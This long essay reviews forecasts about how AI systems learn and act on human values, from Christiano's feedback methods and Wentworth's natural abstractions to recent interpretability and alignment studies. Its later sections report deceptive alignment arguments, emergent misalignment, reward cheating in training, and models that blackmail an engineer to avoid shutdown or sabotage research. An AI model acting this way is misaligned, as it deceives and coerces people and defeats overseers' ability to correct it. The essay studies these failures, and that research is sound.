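One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each task, 26 and 29 of the copying models' summaries were accurate. A version that had first imitated human summaries, and so put more into its own words, produced only 11 and 20 accurate summaries. The researchers had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. They suspected that some judges checked for copied sentences because this was quicker than checking facts.

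A good summary was also hard to define. On four-way choices about Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time and with the hired judges 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The reward model learned the hired judges' habits, which differed from what the researchers wanted. Knowing more about language would not have corrected this, because the fault was in the judgments it learned from.

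During the project, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever the reward model scored lowest. The penalty for drifting away from normal text still worked, so the output was fluent. The researchers had told the judges to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write exactly that. Training ran overnight, and the researchers discovered the problem when it had finished. The reward model had learned what the judges disliked well enough to train another model to produce it.

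### InstructGPT and what the researchers foresaw

Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. They cited Leike and colleagues for the aim of making a model act on its user's intentions, and Christiano and colleagues for the technique. They trained one model to handle all kinds of requests, using many that customers had sent to earlier models, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had trained a separate model for each of their four tasks.

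InstructGPT could often follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about computer code, although its post-training data included little of either. Its knowledge of French, for example, came from pretraining, while the contractors had mostly taught it to treat a request as something to carry out. Leike and colleagues had described this possibility in 2018.

The researchers foresaw the steering method very well. Christiano had the basic idea in 2014, and by 2017 he and his colleagues had most of the procedure that InstructGPT used. Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty for drifting from the original model. Christiano was also right to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would come from methods like those of 2016. He put the chance at "more than 10%", which now looks very cautious, since the leading models of 2026 are still neural networks trained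 by prediction and reinforcement.

These researchers foresaw the source of the concepts later and less clearly. Christiano's 2014 and 2016 essays don't suggest that a machine would learn what people care about by predicting text, and the 2017 experiment used no text. Leike and colleagues briefly mentioned pretraining in 2018. By 2019, after GPT-2 had shown how much a network could learn from web pages, Ziegler and colleagues had built a system around pretraining. Clark had identified the data in 2015 but had no method for steering what a machine learned from them.

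The people who made these proposals were also in a position to carry them out. InstructGPT worked as they had hoped partly because Christiano and his colleagues spent years making the method work. Its success is therefore better evidence that they had chosen a good method than that they could predict what other developers would do.

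## Wentworth's natural abstractions and alignment by default, 2020

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, forecast that a network would come to represent human values during pretraining, by learning to predict the world, and that later training on human feedback might make it act on them. In *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020), he assumed that developers would go on giving networks more data and computing power and keep whatever seemed to work. He gave this about a 10% chance of producing AI that pursued human values.

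The essay, posted on 12 August 2020, came after the GPT-3 paper but doesn't mention GPT-3, and its main example is a network that makes pictures. It is more useful than most earlier forecasts because it divides the argument into steps and puts numbers on them.

### Why a perfect model of people is not enough

Wentworth began with an extreme case, a computer model of every molecule in a group of people. Suppose one of them is Ruth, who wants to call her mother every Sunday but sometimes forgets. The model would predict when she calls and when she forgets, so it must contain her wish to call somewhere, just as Ruth does. But an engineer who wanted a machine to do what Ruth wants would have only the positions of an enormous number of molecules, with nothing to mark which patterns among them are her wishes.

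Wentworth argued that any model that predicts people well enough contains their values, and that the hard part is pointing to them. He called the missing rule for picking them out from everything else in the model the embedding of values. Christiano had made a related point in 2015, when he doubted that a machine could learn which outcomes were good even from exact knowledge of what a person would do.

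A model of every molecule in a forest would include the trees, but would have no labels separating their roots from the soil. Yet Wentworth observed that trained networks often represent trees very simply, with one neuron or one direction in the space of their activations. Networks with different designs and training data do this, so he thought there had to be a general reason.

Wentworth's example was a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A reader, Donald Hobson, suspected that the part of the network labelled "tree" stood for green things, because the grass looked brown in the picture where that part was least active. Wentworth replied that the second network would learn to spot images based on such a crude notion of a tree. Hobson answered that the network might contain the full concept in some complicated form, while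 the simple part that researchers had found represented only greenness. Wentworth accepted that this was plausible, which was a large concession because his argument depends on the representation being simple as well as present.

### What makes an abstraction natural

Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of one part of the world that keeps whatever helps predict distant parts and drops the rest. The exact arrangement of cells in an oak makes no predictable difference a mile away, because countless other small disturbances drown it out. But knowing that it is an oak helps predict what other trees in the same wood look like.

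He gave a more exact version in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Given the right summary, the low-level details of a thing are approximately independent of one another. For two distant parts of a system, this means

P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × P(x₂ | Λ)

where x₁ and x₂ are facts about the two parts and Λ is the summary. Once someone knows Λ, learning x₁ doesn't help to predict x₂.

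Suppose a forester has planted a wood entirely with oaks or entirely with pines, and each is equally likely. In January an oak is bare with probability 0.9, and a pine, which is bare only if it has died, with probability 0.1. A walker who doesn't know what the forester planted gives any one tree a 50% chance of being bare. The chance that two trees at opposite ends of the wood are both bare is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

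After she has seen one bare tree, the chance that the other is bare rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. But if she knows the wood is oak, the chance is 0.9 whatever the first tree looks like. Whether the wood is oak or pine is the natural abstraction here, because it contains everything she could learn about one tree from the other. The hidden fact that a customer has a new baby had the same role in the shop example for Clark's argument.

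Wentworth also proved what he called the telephone theorem. It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is near them. It concludes that the only information to survive over a very long distance is information that passes almost perfectly from each place to the next. In the children's game of telephone, suppose each child mishears a yes or no one time in ten. After n children, the chance that the answer is still correct is

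½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ

This is 90% after one child and 50.6% after 20, barely better than a coin toss. Most facts about an object disappear in this way, and the few that don't are the ones worth having a concept for.

A network can't track every molecule, so it benefits from keeping summaries that are useful in many places. Wentworth's example was a water bottle. It contains a vast number of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation. He expected many kinds of mind to arrive at roughly the same summaries, and he thought these were mostly the concepts people already use.

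He supported this with a counting argument much like the one Yudkowsky had used against Hibbard, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. There are roughly 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple", yet a baby learns the word from one or two examples. The baby must therefore already favour a small number of possible concepts, and Wentworth thought that natural abstractions would explain which ones. The argument shows that babies have a strong bias, but not that machines will share it, since all babies have human brains and evolution could have given them a preference that other learners lack.

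### From trees to human values

Wentworth expected readers to object that human values are too messy to be a natural abstraction, since evolution assembled them from whatever habits happened to help people survive. He answered that trees are messy products of evolution too, but "tree" is still a good summary of them. He thought "human" was a natural abstraction in the same way, and that values were one component of it, as a branching pattern is one component of a tree. He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

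The comparison between values and branches is the weakest part of the argument. Wentworth explained to a reader that the position of each branch is partly random, but the lengths and angles of a species' branches follow a fairly simple and stable distribution. Human values vary in a more troublesome way, because people from two societies can easily agree on which objects are trees and still disagree about whether a daughter should obey her father.

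Wentworth's quick test for a natural abstraction was whether people can usually work out what someone means from a few examples, without a definition. He thought human values obviously passed. A reader called Vaniver pointed out that people can also feel they have understood something that can't exist. An example is a voting system with a set of desirable properties that Arrow's impossibility theorem proves are incompatible. Wentworth agreed that people can form such concepts, but said no real data would support them. "What people want" may be such a concept if it assumes that everyone's wishes are compatible.

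Another reader, avturchin, gave the example of someone fasting, who wants to eat but has decided not to. Wentworth replied that they were both clearly trying to point to the same thing, and that this was evidence for a natural abstraction. But they could agree about fasting and still disagree about harder cases, such as whether a machine should respect a decision made while drunk.

Wentworth later narrowed the claim in the discussion under the post, saying he was fairly confident that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, were natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves. He later complained that almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction. In another discussion, he explained that the 70% had been for the inputs and the general hypothesis about abstractions together, and he raised it to at least 85%.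 He was less confident about values partly because they vary between cultures much more than the concept of a tree does.

Wentworth's 70% applied to "simple embeddings of human values", so anyone judging the forecast should use that wording rather than the narrower claim, even though the narrower claim is more plausible.

Wentworth reasonably added that values needn't be a natural abstraction themselves, as long as they are easy to specify for a system that has already learned many natural abstractions. For example, the wish that an old woman should not be lonely is very hard to describe in terms of molecules, but easy to describe to a network that already represents old women and loneliness. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy restated this in terms of learning theory. A machine that already has the right concepts needs fewer labels to learn what people value, just as OpenAI's sentiment network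 needed few labels to classify reviews.

### The window that the data must hit

Even if a network has a simple representation of human values, developers still have to train it to act on them. This training requires data about what people want, such as ratings, and Wentworth wrote that all such data are only a proxy for human values.

Wentworth hoped that rough data might still work. If the network already represents human values, using that representation would be an easy way to score well in later training. The network would then use real values to predict the ratings, and might never learn exactly how the ratings differ from values. This requires data that are good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how the raters go wrong, and Wentworth warned that such data might not exist.

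Suppose a network represents a million possible goals, one of which is to help people. Picking out that goal takes about 20 bits of information. If raters press the wrong button a tenth of the time, each rating supplies at most 0.53 bits, so about 38 ratings are enough.

Now suppose that in one case out of 50, a confident but wrong answer fools the raters, so that approval and help come apart. In those cases, the goal of winning approval predicts the rating better than the goal of helping does, by an average of

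0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

Averaged over all the ratings, that advantage is about 0.05 bits per rating. If building a model of the raters' mistakes from scratch takes the network an extra 100 bits, approval becomes the better explanation only after about 2,000 ratings, so the window runs from about 40 ratings to about 2,000.

But a network that has read a lot about people may already represent what impresses them. If the goal of winning approval then takes only two more bits to specify than the goal of helping, 40 ratings are enough to favour approval. Any number of ratings large enough to pick out helping would then also be enough to pick out approval.

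A reader, Chris Leong, made this objection without the numbers, arguing that a network that is very good at prediction would also learn what various groups of people say about values. If the data come from what people say, those concepts will fit the data better. Wentworth called this a great explanation and said it was exactly why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstractions hypothesis was right. Ziegler and colleagues had run into a similar problem in 2019, when their reward model learned the hired judges' habits instead of what the researchers wanted from a summary.

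Wentworth emphasized that the data is noisy, but in this example noise barely changes the window's relative size. If raters press the wrong button 40% of the time, the network needs more data to find either the right goal or the wrong one, and the original window moves to between about 700 and 43,000 ratings. The window widens if raters are harder to fool or if the network knows less about how to fool them. Better pretraining therefore helps one step of Wentworth's argument but hurts the next.

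### How he reached 10%

Wentworth gave later training a 10 to 20% chance of producing an aligned AI, provided that the network already had a simple representation of human values. Combining this with the 70% gives:

Low estimate: 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07

High estimate: 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14

His overall short-term figure of about 10% is in the middle of this range, and he halved it for the long term. If the 70% applies only to the things people care about, the calculation must also include the probability that values themselves have a simple representation. If that probability is 50%, for example, the result falls to between 3.5% and 7%.

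Wentworth thought the most likely failure was deception, though not necessarily intentional deception. Developers would select for the appearance of good behavior by trying various training goals and keeping the systems that seemed to behave well. He thought the small chance of success still mattered, because an AI with a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without adding to the errors each time, whereas an AI that had learned to look good would design successors that were even better at it.

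Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that natural abstractions could make deception more likely. A network might learn well what its trainers want, but store it as a fact about the world while pursuing some other goal. It could then use that fact to behave well during training and avoid being changed. A clearer concept of the trainers' wishes would make this easier. Wentworth mostly agreed with Hubinger.

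Wei Dai, another reader, asked what would happen when people are confused about their own values. Dai argued that resolving such confusion seems to take philosophy, and that if a machine could learn philosophy through prediction, some later version of GPT should be able to solve open philosophical problems. Wentworth thought a machine might settle some of these questions by studying people, much as it learns about trees without being given a definition. But he agreed that alignment by default did not have a high chance of success, and that getting to a high chance would probably require real progress on the philosophy.

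In a later review, Kosoy called the post insightful and important, but somewhat too optimistic. Kosoy thought Wentworth had looked harder for flaws in rival methods than in his own, and that a network could still learn a badly wrong rule from the labels no matter how good its concepts were. Wentworth replied that the passage Kosoy criticized compared each method at its best.

### The 2023 critique of the mathematics

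Wentworth spent the following years trying to turn natural abstractions into a mathematical theory. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of this work. They accepted that most possible abstractions are useless, so no sensible learner would adopt them. They were less sure to what extent different learners would share the remaining ones.

One of their objections was that the definitions depend on how a system is described. Two fair coins, each showing 0 or 1, are independent. But the same coins can be described by their sum and difference, which are not independent, because a sum of 2 means the difference must be 0. A definition based on independence could therefore give different abstractions for different descriptions of the same thing. Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred description, since things interact with what is near them. One reviewer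 replied that it is reasonable to describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, a description that mixes facts about distant places.

The reviewers also objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits, while real brains and networks deal with finite distances. They added that the theory didn't explain how a network would store an abstraction. Wentworth agreed with both criticisms and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The storage problem matters most for the 2020 forecast, because a theory of which information a network keeps doesn't show that the network will keep it in a simple form.

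They worried most about the lack of experiments more than three years after Wentworth had started. He said he had run some small ones on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he preferred to find the right theory before producing evidence to convince others. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. Different image networks often develop similar detectors, but separate training runs of the language model BERT learned to handle new tasks in different ways.

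Research on the theory has remained a small field. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it. Most of the useful evidence about Wentworth's forecast comes from interpretability, the study of what is inside trained networks.

### Olah's forecast of clearer concepts

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, had made a related forecast before Wentworth's post. Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), with a warning that this was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. Olah expected the following to happen as models became more powerful:

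1. Very simple models are easy to understand, because people can read their few numbers directly.

2. Somewhat larger networks are confusing. They don't have the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled versions.

3. Stronger networks use clearer concepts, and this continues until roughly human-level performance.

4. Beyond that level, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

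Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image network, was easier to understand than the older and weaker AlexNet. His forecast was about how networks would recognise and represent concepts in general, and he made no special claim about values. He hoped that people could use such a network as a microscope, to learn what it had discovered about the world without letting it act. Wentworth extended this idea into a possible shortcut, in which researchers would find the part of a network that represented human values and use it directly. He doubted that they would recognise it, because nobody knew what kind of mathematical object human values were.

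For several years, this looked difficult. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and one in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

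Nick Cammarata, who started that project and had worked with Olah on the original evidence for superposition, now thinks they misread it. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons mostly group related things in ways researchers had failed to notice. One neuron detected the letters "iy" at the start of training, grew to detect "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

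In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% were not yet understood. He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

The image networks are a more direct test of Olah's forecast. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been interpretable. Cammarata improved the network's design without changing its size or training data, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. A small version might use one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

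Olah was therefore right that better networks would have clearer concepts, but his reason was at least partly wrong. In Cammarata's experiments, small networks had coarse concepts rather than muddled ones, and a better design removed most of the confusion. The coarse concepts fit Wentworth's theory well, since a learner with little capacity should keep only the most widely useful summaries.

### How well the newer evidence holds up

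Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different methods. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on the neurons of another Qwen model and describe each one in words. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some combined unrelated roles.

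In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

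One of their examples shows that a neuron can have a clear effect without representing a deep concept. A neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in text about the writer of the fourth Gospel and in text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, which have only the name in common.

Sceptics doubt that all this amounts to understanding a network. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the leading models is still not understood. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, just as someone could know what every word in a legal code means and still have little idea how a court would apply them together.

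Larger models are also harder to follow as a whole, because explaining any one prediction involves many more neurons, even if each neuron is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needed for its predictions to stay almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold.

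These studies support Wentworth's claim that networks form simple representations of many things people have words for. They give less support to his claim that different learners arrive at the same representations. People can trace how one neuron grew from "iy" to "do it yourself", but another network might plausibly have represented the two separately. The studies also provide little evidence about Olah's prediction of alien concepts, since most of the networks in them are much less capable than the strongest of 2026.

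### The search for a representation of values

Nobody appears to have found a simple representation of human values as a whole. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for the *Titanic* and one for Donald Trump, and others have found representations of emotions. People have values about things like these, so the findings fit Wentworth's later, narrower claim much better than his original one.

The moral direction that Schramowski and colleagues found in BERT comes closer. It is simple and agreed fairly well with people's moral judgments, although the researchers needed their own list of good and bad verbs to find it. But it measured only whether an action sounded acceptable, which leaves out most of what people want from their lives and how they choose between those things.

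A better test would use cases where human values and human approval conflict. For example, a doctor could tell a patient an unwelcome truth or a comforting lie that the patient will never discover. The lie would score higher on a representation of what pleases people, but the truth would often score higher on a representation of what most people value. Agreement with moral judgments about ordinary cases can't distinguish the two representations, because they mostly coincide there. Leong's objection makes this distinction crucial, since a network probably contains both.

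Anthropic, at least, now gives less priority to making a complete inventory of a network's contents. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), its interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking models down into understandable parts, but has moved substantially towards work that can help with safety soon, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

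The other half of Wentworth's mechanism, in which later training uses concepts that a network already has, is better supported. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models before and after further training and found that the further training reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. Some of these models had learned to misbehave, including through emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. Later training can therefore build on a network's existing concepts, as Wentworth expected, but these may be the wrong concepts.

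## Whether models that know human values act on them

Wentworth estimated a 10 to 20% chance that later training would turn a network that already represents human values into an aligned AI. Some earlier writers were much more hopeful, arguing that a machine able to understand what people want would do it, as long as its makers had taught or instructed it sensibly. Their critics replied that understanding what people want does not give a machine a reason to do it. For years neither side could test its view because no machine understood human values well enough, but researchers now have many that do.

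### Loosemore's argument from context

In the early 2010s, writers on AI risk told a story in which people program a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Richard Loosemore thought the story contradicted itself. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he asked how a machine could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity and still conclude that being kind to people might mean forcing something terrible on them.

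Loosemore blamed the storytellers' assumption that the machine would be designed to reason in explicit logical statements, one of which is its goal. Once this machine reaches a conclusion, no context can make it reconsider. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argued that an intelligent machine would instead know that its concepts fit the world imperfectly, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut long searches short. It would therefore have good reason to suspect a mistake in its own reasoning when its makers protested about the drip.

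Loosemore instead proposed a system that satisfies a large number of weak constraints at once, as he thought human brains do. The same kind of mechanism would handle its knowledge and its motives, so no single badly worded goal could send it off course. He predicted that a logic-based machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself this way.

He illustrated the argument in a Facebook exchange with Kaj Sotala, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reprinted in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Sotala described a machine that stacks blocks, turns off the lights and discusses a sonnet when people ask it to. It can do this only by using context to work out what they mean, so a machine that ignored context badly enough to propose the drip should have failed much earlier. Loosemore used the example to ask why a machine that can admit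 a plan contradicts everything it knows about its goal, and carry out the plan anyway, didn't write a sonnet when someone asked it to stack blocks.

### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2013 with the slogan "The genie knows, but doesn't care." He agreed that a superintelligence would understand people's wishes, perhaps better than the people themselves did. But he argued that its goal would still be whatever its programmers had managed to write before it could understand those wishes. Telling it to become friendly once it understood friendliness wouldn't solve the problem, because the programmers would have to turn that instruction into criteria too, and the machine would follow those criteria, including any mistakes in them.

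The disagreement is easier to see in the standard formula for a machine that pursues a goal. It picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

where P is what the machine believes about the results of its actions and U is how much its goal favours each result. Learning about the world improves P and leaves U alone.

Suppose a care home uses such a machine to raise its residents' scores on a daily mood survey. Sedating everyone would bring the average to 9 out of 10, and a garden party would bring it to 7. The residents say they don't want to be sedated, and the machine updates its model of what they want, but the survey score under sedation is still 9, so it sedates them. Now suppose U is instead the chance that a resident who understood the plan would agree to it. The residents' objections are evidence that lowers the machine's estimate of U for sedation from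 perhaps 0.4 to 0.01, so it organises the party.

Loosemore's argument works only for the second machine. The first machine's beliefs don't contradict each other, because "they don't want this" and "this scores 9" are both true. Similarly, a woman can be certain that her parents raised her to be a dentist and still prefer to paint. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, points out that the machine in Yudkowsky's scenarios listens to people's protests and updates its beliefs. It understands that its makers now regard the goal as a mistake, but they never built it to share their desires.

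The question about the sonnet is harder to dismiss. A machine that regularly misread what people meant would fail simple tests, and its developers would correct it or give up on it. Gross misreadings are therefore unlikely in any system that reaches the market, and a current language model asked to make people happy doesn't recommend the drip. But, as Yudkowsky had warned Hibbard, a bad goal can go unnoticed while a machine has little power. Without access to the medicine cabinet, the care home's machine would organise garden parties and pass every inspection for years.

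Bensinger was wrong about the order of events. He expected programmers to write a goal into a fairly simple machine, which might become very good at improving its own code before it understood morality. Instead, language models learned a great deal about ordinary morality while they were still poor at most practical work. Developers can therefore describe their goals in English to a system that already has most of the concepts. Loosemore was also closer to right about the design, since neural networks have no list of logical statements with the goal written at the top. But this makes it harder to know what the goal U is, or whether a network has a single well-defined goal at all. Developers choose the training but have to infer from the model's behaviour what it learned to pursue.

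Both sides had made the dispute harder to settle by treating several separate claims as one. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that the real problem was communicating what "good" means, while Bensinger wrote in 2013 that it was making a machine care. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015) criticised a well-known 2012 paper from the institute for similarly mixing the claim that an AI with no hostile goals can still be dangerous with the claim that human values are especially hard to give to a machine. Sotala conceded to Loosemore that hardly any interesting concept has a short definition, so human values are not a special case in lacking one. The care home's machine is an example of an AI that is dangerous without hostile goals, and it remains dangerous however easy human values are to define.

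### Goertzel's case for bringing up a machine

Goertzel found Loosemore's reasoning hard to follow in places but liked the intuition behind it, and tried to state something easier to defend. His Value Learning Thesis has three conditions:

1. A machine grows from below human intelligence to roughly human level over some period.

2. Throughout that time, people teach it some variety of human values consistently and thoroughly, in its real dealings with them as well as in the abstract.

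3. It has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask.

Goertzel thought that such a machine would very probably act on human values once it reached human level. He argued that human values are so complicated that holding them is much easier than faking them. Liars have to keep track of their lies, and people who live for a long time in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also pointed to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person does something and when they see someone else do it. He took them as a sign that the brain saves effort by using the same machinery for being oneself and for understanding others.

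Goertzel's second thesis in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* concerned how the machine's values would evolve afterwards. If the machine improved itself cautiously, he expected its values to drift in much the same way as those of people upgrading their own brains. He accepted that both sets of values might become very strange to us. He admitted that the two theses were far from proven, but thought them more solid than the arguments for expecting disaster.

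His own account of human values weakens the argument about faking. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe what people value. A machine that fakes these values needs the same description, plus a goal of its own and a rule for when to pursue it, which might take another 50 bits. Holding the values is simpler by only 50 bits, so a small reward for pursuing something else could offset the difference. Leading language models don't meet the third condition either, because developers give them a lot of computing power to reason with before they act.

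Goertzel also considered only a machine that has the values and one that pretends to have them. Without pretending, a machine could act on those values in the situations its teachers covered and on something else in other situations. Most of the recent evidence concerns this kind of failure.

### Preferences nobody asked for

In February 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences at all. They gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, over and over, with many different pairs. They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices, using a formula in which the probability of choosing x over y is

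Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is the average value of an outcome to the model, σ is how much that value varies between questions, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If a model's choices were random or cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), no set of values would fit them well. The fit was good for large models and improved as models became more capable.

Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Yet it could have explained that most people think lives are equally valuable in every country. These results are evidence against the view that a model's preferences will match its knowledge of what people value.

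The exchange rate sounds more extreme than the choices behind it may have been. Suppose a model's value for saving lives rises by one unit whenever the number of lives is multiplied by ten, and that it values saving any given number of Japanese lives one unit more than saving the same number of American lives. If σ is 1 for both, the model picks the Japanese when the numbers are equal with probability

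Φ(1/√2) = 0.76

This is a definite bias, but about a quarter of the answers go the other way. The questions were hypothetical, and the model had to pick one side. The answers are better evidence that models have preferences of their own than that a model would act on these particular preferences if it were running a hospital.

### How bad code made a model worse in general

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported what happened when they trained GPT-4o on just 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure programs and didn't mention the security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. But when asked about other things, such as its wishes or its thoughts on people and machines, the model sometimes recommended violence or said that AI should rule over humans. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions,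 while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Their most informative comparison kept the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users said they needed insecure examples for a computer security class. A model trained on this version wrote bad code but did not become generally hostile. The harm therefore came from what the code implied about its writer. A programmer who secretly plants flaws in a stranger's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and GPT-4o had learned enough about people from its training data to connect the two.

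This is strong evidence that a model's learned concepts of good and bad character can influence its conduct, as the optimists hoped. But training can lead a model to act on the wrong character as easily as the right one. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem in 2019, when a reversed sign made their model write what the judges disliked.

In June 2025 OpenAI researchers identified patterns inside these misaligned models that corresponded to a villainous persona, and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore normal conduct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the same broad misalignment could arise in a more realistic way, when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning without anyone choosing to train it on bad examples. The model became much less misaligned when the training instructions permitted cheating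 on those tasks. As with the security class, what the model learned from the behaviour depended on what the behaviour implied about its character.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

If bad conduct can spread from a narrow lesson, good conduct might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier research had put Claude 4 models and other companies' models in fictional dilemmas where they could achieve their goals by doing something plainly wrong. In one, an AI email assistant learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

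Models that resorted to blackmail typically recognized the ethical problem. One wrote that using the affair as leverage could be considered blackmail and called this an ethical grey area, but argued that its assigned goal was important enough to justify it. Bensinger's slogan fits this example well, since the model identified the objection and overrode it.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training.

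| Extra training | Size in tokens | Rate of wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row shows a surprisingly poor result. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the test, the model still gave in about two-thirds as often as before. Examples that included good reasons for the AI's actions worked much better, although the actions themselves were no better.

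The last row is the best evidence so far that knowledge of human values can come to guide a model's behaviour. In training, a user described an ethical problem, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting round the people meant to supervise the work, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model never faced a temptation itself. In the test, it had to decide what to do, using tools, rather than give advice. Practice in advising others carried over to its own behaviour, and the training needed about a twenty-eighth as much data as the 85-million-token set.

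The quality of the training examples mattered a great deal. The researchers had a model draft each piece of advice and then rewrite it to fit Claude's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of wrongdoing was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training. Choosing training examples with Anthropic's reward model at the time had worked worse than removing the examples of bad behaviour. The researchers think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such a situation. So the developers had to improve the model's judgment of these cases before they could train it to act on that judgment.

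Kutasov and colleagues attribute blackmail by Claude 4, a model that behaves well in conversation, mainly to gaps in its training. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and does what AIs in such stories do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

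That result is awkward for the forecasters who wanted machines to learn from everything people had written, because the written record includes decades of science fiction about murderous computers as well as human morals. Kutasov and colleagues tried to offset this fiction by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Few of these texts involved anything like blackmail. With a large, well-made set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits persisted after later reinforcement learning.

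These results support Goertzel's hope that people can bring up a machine to act well. He expected thorough practice in real situations to be enough, but in these experiments the machine also needed to learn why the right action was right.

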